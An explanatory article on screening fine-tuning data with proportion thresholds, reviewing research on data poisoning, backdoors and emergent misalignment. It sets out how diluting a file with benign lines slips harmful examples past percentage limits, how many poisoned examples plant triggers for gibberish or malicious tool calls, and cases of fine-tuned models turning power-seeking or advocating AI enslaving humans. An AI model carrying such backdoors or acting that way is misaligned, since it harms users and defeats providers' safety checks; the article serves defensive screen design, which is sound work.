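# Harmful examples hidden at low proportions in training and prompt data, and how to design screens that catch them

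## How does a proportion threshold decide whether data is acceptable?

Some companies let customers train an AI model on their own data, and screen that data for harmful content before or after training. A proportion threshold is one way to decide whether to accept the data. The company rejects the whole dataset only if the share flagged by its screen exceeds a fixed value. The same kind of rule can apply to the contents of one long prompt or the requests from one account.

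### Training files and classifiers

A language model predicts the next word of a text. In pretraining, its developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) on a very large body of text until the predictions become good. According to Microsoft, the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, consisted of a filtered crawl of the web (60% of the weighted mix), other web text, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model is trained further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a specific purpose, such as answering in a company's house style or sorting support tickets.

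The customer sends those examples to the provider in a training file. Each line holds one example, normally a prompt and the response the customer wants the model to learn. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten lines and recommends starting with 50 well-made examples. Microsoft has the same minimum but advises hundreds or thousands of lines, and accepts files of up to 512 megabytes.

Providers have reason to check training and prompt data for harmful examples, meaning training examples or prompts whose content would teach or request behaviour that the provider forbids. A model can learn a lot from a few of them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that ten were enough to override many of the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $0.20 in training fees.

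Providers screen these files with a moderation classifier, a separate model that grades or scores how harmful a piece of text appears to be. The classifier behind Microsoft's content filters sorts text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Other classifiers return a number, which is higher when the text is more likely to break a rule.

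Two limits apply, and they are easy to confuse. The cut-off for a single item sets how severe a line must be before the screen flags it. The limit for the whole file sets the number or share of flagged lines that the provider will accept.

Suppose a classifier grades a file of 1,000 lines and rates 960 as safe, 25 as low, 12 as medium and 3 as high. With the item cut-off at medium, the screen flags 15 lines, or 1.5%. With the cut-off at low, it flags 40 lines, or 4%. A provider that rejects files above 2% would therefore accept this file with the medium cut-off but reject it with the low one. So a statement like "we reject files that are more than 2% harmful" means little unless the provider also gives the item cut-off.

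Microsoft tests AI applications using a measure called the defect rate, which is the percentage of items in a test set that exceed a severity threshold. A proportion threshold sets the maximum acceptable value for a rate like this.

### What providers publish about their limits

Microsoft documents its screening in the most detail. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company checks a customer's file for its four categories of harm before training starts. If the check finds harmful content above a specified severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Read literally, this means a single line above that level fails the whole file. But Microsoft doesn't state the level or say whether a few such lines may pass, so the literal reading could be wrong.

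In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a customer complaint, Ayala (2025) posted the message that came back with a rejected file, which had failed for "violence (70)". The 70 is presumably the number of flagged lines. Ayala had no way to tell whether a lower number would have passed, or whether Microsoft compared the 70 with the length of the file.

Microsoft also tests the fine-tuned model. It simulates conversations with the model, runs the answers through its harm measures, and blocks deployment if harmful answers come up at more than "an acceptable rate". This is a proportion threshold applied to outputs, and again Microsoft does not publish the figure. Microsoft announced these tests in May 2024 in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024). A customer who pauses a job gets a usable copy of the partly trained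 model only after the safety evaluation. Microsoft confirms in its current transparency note that it checks both training data and outputs, and that customers cannot change the thresholds. By contrast, Microsoft lets every customer choose the severity cut-off in its ordinary content filters for models in use, and asks for special approval only to switch filters off.

A customer can lower the proportion of harmful lines in a file by adding benign ones. They cannot lower the rate in the output test this way, because Microsoft chooses which conversations to simulate. However, the test can only count bad behaviour that those conversations happen to bring out.

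OpenAI probably accepts fine-tuning files that contain a small amount of policy-violating data. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer quotes the company's error message for a rejected file, which lists "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" as a possible reason. OpenAI does not appear to have published the limit, and "too many" could refer to a number of lines or a share of the file. The message also lists a second possible reason, that the file tries to produce outputs that break the policies, so a customer who receives it does not learn which test the file failed or by what margin.

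Google and Amazon have published less on this question. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the process from choosing a model to deleting it and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, but it mentions neither a check for harmful content in the training file nor a limit on how much is allowed. Google may well run such a check without documenting it there. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* does describe filters on Gemini models' responses, some with blocking thresholds that customers can configure.

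Amazon's documentation also deals with models in use. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* reserves AWS's right to run automated detection on Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers. For customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content without human review. It is not clear whether Amazon publishes a limit on harmful lines in a training file.

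The OpenAI case is about to become history. On its deprecations page, OpenAI sets out how it is winding down self-serve fine-tuning:

- From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From July 2, 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create jobs.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers cannot create new jobs either.

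Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, that happens on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last new fine-tuning jobs. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page already listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Much of what outsiders know about file checks comes from this platform, which will soon take no new files. Any company that accepts training data from others, or screens its own, still faces the same design problem.

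### Why anyone tolerates a share above zero

If a screen instead rejected any file with a single flagged line, one classifier mistake could reject a harmless file, and at least one mistake is more likely in a larger file.

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier wrongly flags one benign line in 200 and that its errors are independent. A harmless file of 100 lines then has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of passing with no flags. The chance falls to 0.7% for 1,000 lines and is practically zero for 10,000 lines, where the provider should expect about 50 false flags. If the provider rejected every file with even one flag, it would turn away almost every customer with a harmless file of 1,000 lines or more.

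The same calculation shows why a provider might choose a proportion over a fixed number. False flags increase in proportion to file size, from about 5 in 1,000 benign lines to 50 in 10,000 and 500 in 100,000. A fixed allowance of ten flagged lines would work for the smallest of these files but reject the other two every time. A 1% limit is twice the false-flag rate at any file size. It would reject a harmless file of 1,000 lines only a little more than one time in a hundred, and one of 10,000 lines hardly ever. A proportion threshold is therefore a reasonable way to allow for the false flags that a harmless file will produce.

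A classifier can also correctly flag text about violence or abuse that the customer needs for a legitimate purpose, such as a hospital's notes on self-harm or a law firm's files on assaults. Ayala's organisation was building its own classifier, which had to learn from the violent lines, so removing them was "not a useful option". Microsoft had allowed the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but this approval did not apply to the check on training data.

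AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) says that businesses with an approved purpose can adjust moderation when they use Nova models, in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. They can't change some other controls, including those that protect children and privacy. Tolerance for flagged data should likewise vary by category. A company can accept some flagged material about violence, because much of it will be innocent, but accept none in a category where hardly any could be innocent.

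Google warns developers that over-filtering can cause unintended harm and make an application less useful. Google Cloud recommends building separate test sets of harmful and benign items to measure how much harm a configuration catches and how often it blocks benign content. A provider choosing a file limit needs both measurements too, because a limit strict enough to catch harmful files can also block too many benign ones.

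Posts on developers' forums illustrate this, though only as anecdotes from people who had just had a file refused. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer had run the dataset through OpenAI's public moderation tool at the extremely strict threshold of 0.001, and it flagged nothing. The same file had trained GPT-3.5 without trouble. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer retrained on an old dataset with the same settings, and the resulting model failed a safety test that the earlier one had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. Screens can also miss harmful data, as a developer suspected in *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model* after filtering every prompt with OpenAI's tool and still getting occasional discriminatory or violent output.

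### The arithmetic of dilution

An allowance wide enough to absorb false flags also leaves room for lines that really are harmful, and the room grows with the file.

If a file of N lines contains k harmful examples, k is the count and k/N is the share. Dilution means lowering the share by adding benign examples while the count stays the same. A rule with a limit t accepts the file as long as k is no greater than t × N. The table applies this rule to 50 harmful examples with a limit of 1%, generously assuming that the classifier makes no mistakes.

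| Lines in the file | Share if 50 lines are harmful | Most harmful lines that a 1% limit accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 1,000 |

The rule rejects the first file and accepts the other two, although all three contain the same 50 harmful examples. A better classifier would not help, because the classifier in the table is already perfect. Dilution can also happen without anyone planning it, as when a company merges a small, abusive chat log with a large, clean one.

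The number of harmful lines that a percentage limit allows depends on the size of the file. In a file of 50 lines, the size OpenAI suggests starting with, one harmful line is 2% of the total, so a 1% limit allows none. A file that fills Microsoft's 512 megabytes with lines of about a kilobyte each has roughly half a million lines, and the same limit would allow about 5,000 harmful ones. It seems unlikely that a safety team would approve 5,000 harmful lines outright, but whoever chose the percentage may have had much smaller files in mind.

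Researchers in 2024 and 2025 found a commercial check with a similar tolerance, which accepted files that were about 2% harmful. How much that matters depends on how models learn, and there is evidence that the number of harmful examples can matter more than their share. If benign examples cancelled out harmful ones in training, the share would be the right thing to limit, and a diluted file would be about as safe as it looks.

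## Does the number of harmful examples matter, or their share?

The number matters much more than the share when the harm is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only if its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The evidence is strongest for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For more complicated behaviours, the number still seems to be decisive, but many more examples are needed.

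The evidence comes from poisoning experiments, in which researchers mix examples meant to change a model's behaviour into clean training data and measure how many are needed to change it. These poisoned examples do not have to look harmful.

### From percentages to counts

Until 2025, studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage of the data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed 0.1%. This seemed plausible because Carlini and colleagues (2023) had argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia, which comes to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

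Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage of poisoned data amounts to more tokens. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

Meanwhile, fine-tuning studies had found that small numbers of examples could change a model's behavior. Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an older Google model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails with ten examples. Those ten made up the whole training file, so the harmful share was 100%, and we can't tell from the result whether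 the count or the share was responsible. Finding out required an experiment that held one fixed and varied the other.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this on a large scale. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

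The planted behaviour was producing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

To measure success, they gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so gibberish scores high. They counted it as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text had noticeably degraded by then.

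The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison. Its poisoned share was about 600 times smaller than the older assumption of 0.1%.

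The experiments tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so they give a rough measure of how "near-constant" the number needed is. That number could have risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without changing which runs passed or failed. The curves recorded during training make so large a rise less likely, because the backdoor appeared after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, and with 500 documents the curves for all sizes overlapped.

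Model size and clean data also grew together. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide a real dilution effect from the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text are some evidence against this, because they varied the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size and the result barely changed. Fourfold is a narrow range, though, and the fine-tuning experiments cover a far wider one.

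### Why densely packed poison works less well

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of pretraining experiments on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and measured the attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. After the model had seen a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate was similar whatever the share.

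They also took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway, and near the end, and trained each on the same poison at the same learning rate (how much each update changes the model). All three learned the behaviour after about four batches. The last checkpoint had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but this made no visible difference.

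The share of each training batch that was poisoned also mattered. A batch is a group of examples that the model processes before adjusting its weights once, an update called a gradient step. When a large part of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so packing many poisoned examples into one step wastes most of them.

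Each Pythia training batch held 1,024 sequences of text. If an attacker has 1,024 poisoned sequences, the model trains on them for two steps when they fill half of each poisoned batch, and for ten steps when they fill 10%. In the checkpoint experiment, every sequence in a poisoned batch was poisoned, so four batches used about 4,100 poisoned sequences. That is 16 times the 250 documents that had been enough for the gibberish behaviour, but the behaviours and models also differ, so density can't be the only reason for the gap.

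The hypothesis is plausible but untested, since nobody has varied the number of gradient steps while holding everything else fixed. The effect also appeared only at densities that a real attacker would be unlikely to reach. If the hypothesis is right, adding clean data to a small, heavily poisoned file could sometimes help the attacker by spreading the poison over more steps, which would make proportion thresholds less reliable.

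### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

In the fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, scattered the poisoned examples at random, and ran each setting five times. The attack's success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

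They then fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the file and β is the number of poisoned ones. Because β is in an exponent of an exponent, a few more poisoned examples make up for a great many more clean ones. The table compares how many poisoned examples the formula gives for a 50% success rate with how many an attacker would need if only their share mattered.

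| Examples in the file | Poisoned examples needed, by the formula | Needed if only the share mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 170 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1,700 |

When the dataset grows a hundredfold, this backdoor needs three or four more harmful examples to work half the time. A 1% limit allows 1,000 harmful lines in the largest file, about 50 times as many as the backdoor needs to work at that rate.

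The formula describes the shape of the relationship better than it predicts exact counts. Its predicted success rate never exceeds 86%, but a model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data points.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high rate of harmful compliance. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. For the switch to German, GPT-3.5 passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the file had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 lines. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest file and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The batch size was one, so every poisoned example got its own gradient step at every file size. This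 makes the comparison of count with share unusually clean, but the evidence is thin because most counts at the largest size had a single run.

The smallest count reported for GPT-3.5 is lower still. With the learning rate at 16 times the service's standard setting, 20 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 were enough to pass 80%, compared with 90 at the standard setting. The number needed therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the model, and a provider that lets customers choose the learning rate should plan for the highest one it allows.

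For every poisoned example in the Llama files, the team included one harmful question without the trigger, answered by a refusal, so the refusals grew in step with the poison. Only the ordinary, harmless instruction data grew a hundredfold. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data does little to cancel a backdoor, but it leaves open whether clean data that directly contradicts the planted behaviour would do more.

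### Harder behaviours need far more than 250

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones may need more data. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training. Two studies from 2026 explore these limitations, both using backdoors planted in agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands on a computer.

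In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to make an extra, malicious tool call whenever a trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half the training data, but success became common from about 1,000.

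They conclude that the count decides and the share doesn't. The first half of that is well supported. The second is weaker than they make it sound, because runs with a higher poisoned share did succeed more often:

| Poisoned share of the file | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
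| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Apart from one dip, the trend is upward. This doesn't prove that share matters, because the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, and runs with a high share also tend to have a high count. But a fourfold range also tests dilution much less severely than the hundredfold range in the Llama experiments. The best evidence here that count matters is that several hundred poisoned examples failed at any share up to about half.

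The threshold is also blurry. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differing only in random seed, had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, the usual sign of how well training went, were almost identical. So an attack with a count near the threshold may succeed or fail, and the provider can't tell which from the training statistics.

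The benign examples did clearly keep the backdoor hidden. When benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added the realistic later training that the 2025 experiments lacked. They poisoned only the pretraining text of three Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). They then put each model through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was designed to make the model run a command the attacker chose.

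They sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any response contained the command. Even with this measure, which favors the attacker, all five runs with 250 poisoned documents had 0% success. With 2,500 documents, the highest success rate after all the training was 1.4%.

This is a real limit on the 2025 finding. It would be wrong to say that 250 documents can plant any backdoor in a finished product. What it doesn't do is revive the percentage assumption, because these runs are too noisy to separate count from share. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 poisoned documents into three corpora of different sizes, and used the same kind of trigger each time:

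| Model size | Poisoned share of the text | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results are not similar, as we would expect if only the count mattered, and the first is not the highest, as we would expect if only the share mattered. The differences are probably mostly due to chance. Each row is a single run, and when Hu and colleagues repeated a 4-billion-parameter run at a 0.1% share with three seeds, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

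Model size has a clearer effect. In one comparison, every model was trained on the same text with a 0.1% share of poisoned examples, so both count and share were fixed. The more effective kind of trigger worked on an average of 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. This fits the suggestion that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. It also means a count that is safe for today's model may not be safe for a larger successor.

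The experiments with a trigger give very different numbers:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | Depends on the learning rate | 20 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B | Malicious tool call | Fewer than 750 | Often from about 1,000 |
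| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, then three stages of clean training | Attacker's command | 250 | Unclear; 50,000 gave between 0.6% and 20.8% success |

Each team set its own threshold for success, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The number of harmful examples needed ranges from tens to tens of thousands, and the behaviour and the training explain more of that range than the size of the dataset does. No single number applies to every case, so a provider choosing how many harmful examples to tolerate has to decide which behaviours it is worried about. The behaviours that take the fewest examples to teach set the strictest limit.

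### Theories in terms of share

Two theory papers from September 2026 describe poisoning in terms of the share of harmful examples. The one about backdoors is in tension with the view that the number of examples is what matters. The other doesn't conflict with that view because it is about a different kind of harm.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison damages a model's general quality. They pretrained models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean and poisoned text and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

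Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants that depend on model size and training time. If a is 1, cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth.

The exponent a was not a whole number, although standard theory predicts a = 2. In that theory, a clean model sits at the minimum of a smooth error curve. A small share ε of poison shifts the model away from the minimum by an amount proportional to ε, and error near the minimum rises with the square of that shift. The paper proves that smooth models of this type can only give whole-number exponents, so the observed exponent must come from something less smooth.

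Their candidate is data with a heavy tail, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They work this out in a simplified model where each training example bears on a single feature. If every feature has plenty of clean data, that data dilutes the poison. If each feature has only a few clean examples, they can't outweigh a poisoned one, and the share of poison only determines how many features are hit. For one setting of the tail, the exponent a is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data, so cutting the share to a hundredth reduces the damage 100-fold when data is plentiful but only 10-fold when it is scarce.

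All of this is consistent with the near-constant count. The poisoned text in these experiments contained a trigger, but the power law describes only how the models did on clean text without it. Together, the two results predict that a diluted attack can leave a working backdoor and almost no general damage, because adding clean data while the count stays fixed reduces the damage but doesn't remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues saw something similar. After pretraining, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%, so a provider that checked only general quality would have noticed nothing.

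Seddik and Seddik (2026) cite the near-constant finding as their motivation in the backdoor study *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They analyse a single-neuron classifier to find how strong a trigger must be at a given poisoned share. If the neuron can't adapt its internal features to the data, reducing the share 100-fold requires a trigger ten times stronger. If it can, as modern networks do, the trigger need only be about three times stronger.

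So dilution weakens the attack less in a network that learns features, but it still weakens it. With a trigger of fixed strength, this theory implies that enough clean data eventually defeats the attack, whereas in the 2025 experiments the same kind of poison kept working as clean data grew. The mismatch is probably because the theory assumes that training reaches the best possible fit to unlimited data. In that setting, one can define the share of examples that are poisoned, but not a finite number of poisoned examples or gradient steps. The theory can suggest why backdoors need so few poisoned examples, but neither it nor the theory of general damage can derive the finding that a constant number is enough as clean data grows.

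### Why clean data might leave a backdoor alone

The best explanation so far is an informal argument. Training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong. A poisoned example with the trigger produces a large error at first, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A clean example without the trigger gets the same answer whether or not the backdoor exists, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor, and a million such examples do hardly more than a thousand. By this argument, whether the model learns the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

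The measurements mostly fit this argument. A Llama model with a working backdoor still refused every harmful test question that lacked the trigger, so more examples of such refusals had almost nothing to correct. The theory of general damage, which considers each feature separately, also supports the argument if a trigger is treated as a feature about which clean data gives no information. But the argument is incomplete, because long clean training after the poisoning does weaken some backdoors. The weights that store a backdoor presumably have other functions too, and so drift as training continues.

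Whether the number or the share matters may also depend on the trigger. If harmful examples teach a model to behave badly in general, rather than only when a trigger appears, ordinary examples of good behaviour directly contradict them. The share of harmful examples could then matter much more than it does for a backdoor.

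## How much harmful data changes a model's general behaviour?

The amount depends on the behaviour. A few dozen harmful examples in a file of thousands can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. When the rest of the file was good advice, broadly malicious behaviour has usually taken far more, somewhere between 25% and 90% of 6,000 examples. None of these changes needs a trigger, so ordinary users can run into them.

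### Lost refusals

Fine-tuning can undo some of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, measured this effect in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, most of which were school maths problems and the rest harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows how harmful the model's output was afterwards (higher is worse).

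| Safety-training examples | No harmful examples | 100 harmful | 300 harmful | 500 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 5,000 | 3.3 | 22.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |

Training on 100 harmful examples did three times as much damage to the model with the least safety training as to the one with the most. With 500 harmful examples, the amount of earlier safety training made little difference. So a tolerable number for one model may be too high for another, even if both have the same architecture. The smallest number tested was 100, and fewer might also have had an effect.

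An earlier paper, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), used smaller doses and many more models. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training file had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful requests with helpful answers and the rest were passages from books. The models trained on each file five times. The researchers sent them 50 harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how specific, convincing and free of refusals they were.

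Larger models generally changed more at the same harmful share. The regression coefficient was 0.063 per unit of log model size, so a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher (if the logarithm is natural). The trend was weaker but still statistically significant in a second test, where the harmful examples were politically slanted answers about Joe Biden. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models changed less. Bowen and colleagues suggest this could be because of distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output, or because the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to change.

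The study found no strong evidence that the effect of model size fades when a smaller share of the data is harmful, but it tested no share below 0.5%. Every file had 5,000 examples, so the number of harmful examples rose with their share, and the effects of the two can't be separated.

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B's rate, measured when it answered without reasoning first, fell by 31 points. These results are exploratory and come from only 35 requests, but they suggest that even a perfect screen for harmful examples would not preserve all of a model's refusals. They also suggest that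 some of the change Bowen and colleagues measured may have come from the book passages.

### What emergent misalignment is

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports the rate in that work as about 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

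The leading explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model already knows how to play. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which a person can interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and found a feature that had become much more active. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

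On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including malicious ones. When it is trained to predict bad medical advice, behaving more like a malicious character reduces its errors. Such a character also gives bad financial advice and wants power over people, so the model picks up those tendencies too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

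This would explain why the proportion of harmful examples could matter more for general behaviour than for a backdoor. A malicious character is likely to write a file of bad advice but unlikely to write one of mostly good advice, so each correct answer would push the model away from that character.

### How much bad advice produces it

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on files of 6,000 examples, varying the proportions of correct and incorrect answers. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Subtly incorrect health advice produced misalignment when it made up 25% of the file (1,500 examples). Insecure code had a mild effect at 75% (4,500 examples). The team cautions that these shares are not lower bounds, because earlier poisoning studies changed models with much smaller ones.

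In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) used the same model and file size but needed a much higher share of incorrect data to cause misalignment. They varied the share from 10% to 90% and saw noticeable misalignment from finance, health and legal advice only above 75%. Incorrect code had no such effect at any share. One reason for the difference may be that they tested the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer and so could miss occasional misaligned ones. They also call the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant in their results section but describe a dramatic drop in safety at 10% in their conclusion, so I'd give neither statement much weight.

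A low rate of misaligned answers to general questions doesn't show that the harmful data did no damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. Neither model gave misaligned answers to general questions, but prompts with related cues did produce some.

The training method can matter as much as the amount of harmful data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure coding answers using two methods. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, made 3.4% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made more than 20% of answers misaligned, so full fine-tuning does not reliably keep misalignment low.

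### Reasoning can hide the change

Kaplan ran the most detailed dose experiment, starting with 6,000 medical questions and replacing a growing share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The main test used 30 questions, each worded six ways, and measured whether the fine-tuned models would decline chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than their task needed. The table shows the change in the percentage of acceptable answers, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

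| Harmful examples (share) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (25%) | Not tested | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 3,000 (50%) | Not tested | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 4,500 (75%) | −18.6 | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 5,400 (90%) | −26.5 | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 6,000 (100%) | −30.6 | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unaffected until 90% of the training file was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights showed a change that grew steadily with the proportion of harmful examples. The change at 25% was too small to distinguish from chance, but the 1,500 harmful examples did affect the model's medical advice. It gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, compared with none after training on correct advice. Llama, which has no separate reasoning phase, also changed more at each higher proportion. The lowest proportion tested on Llama was 75%,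 so the experiment can't show where the change began.

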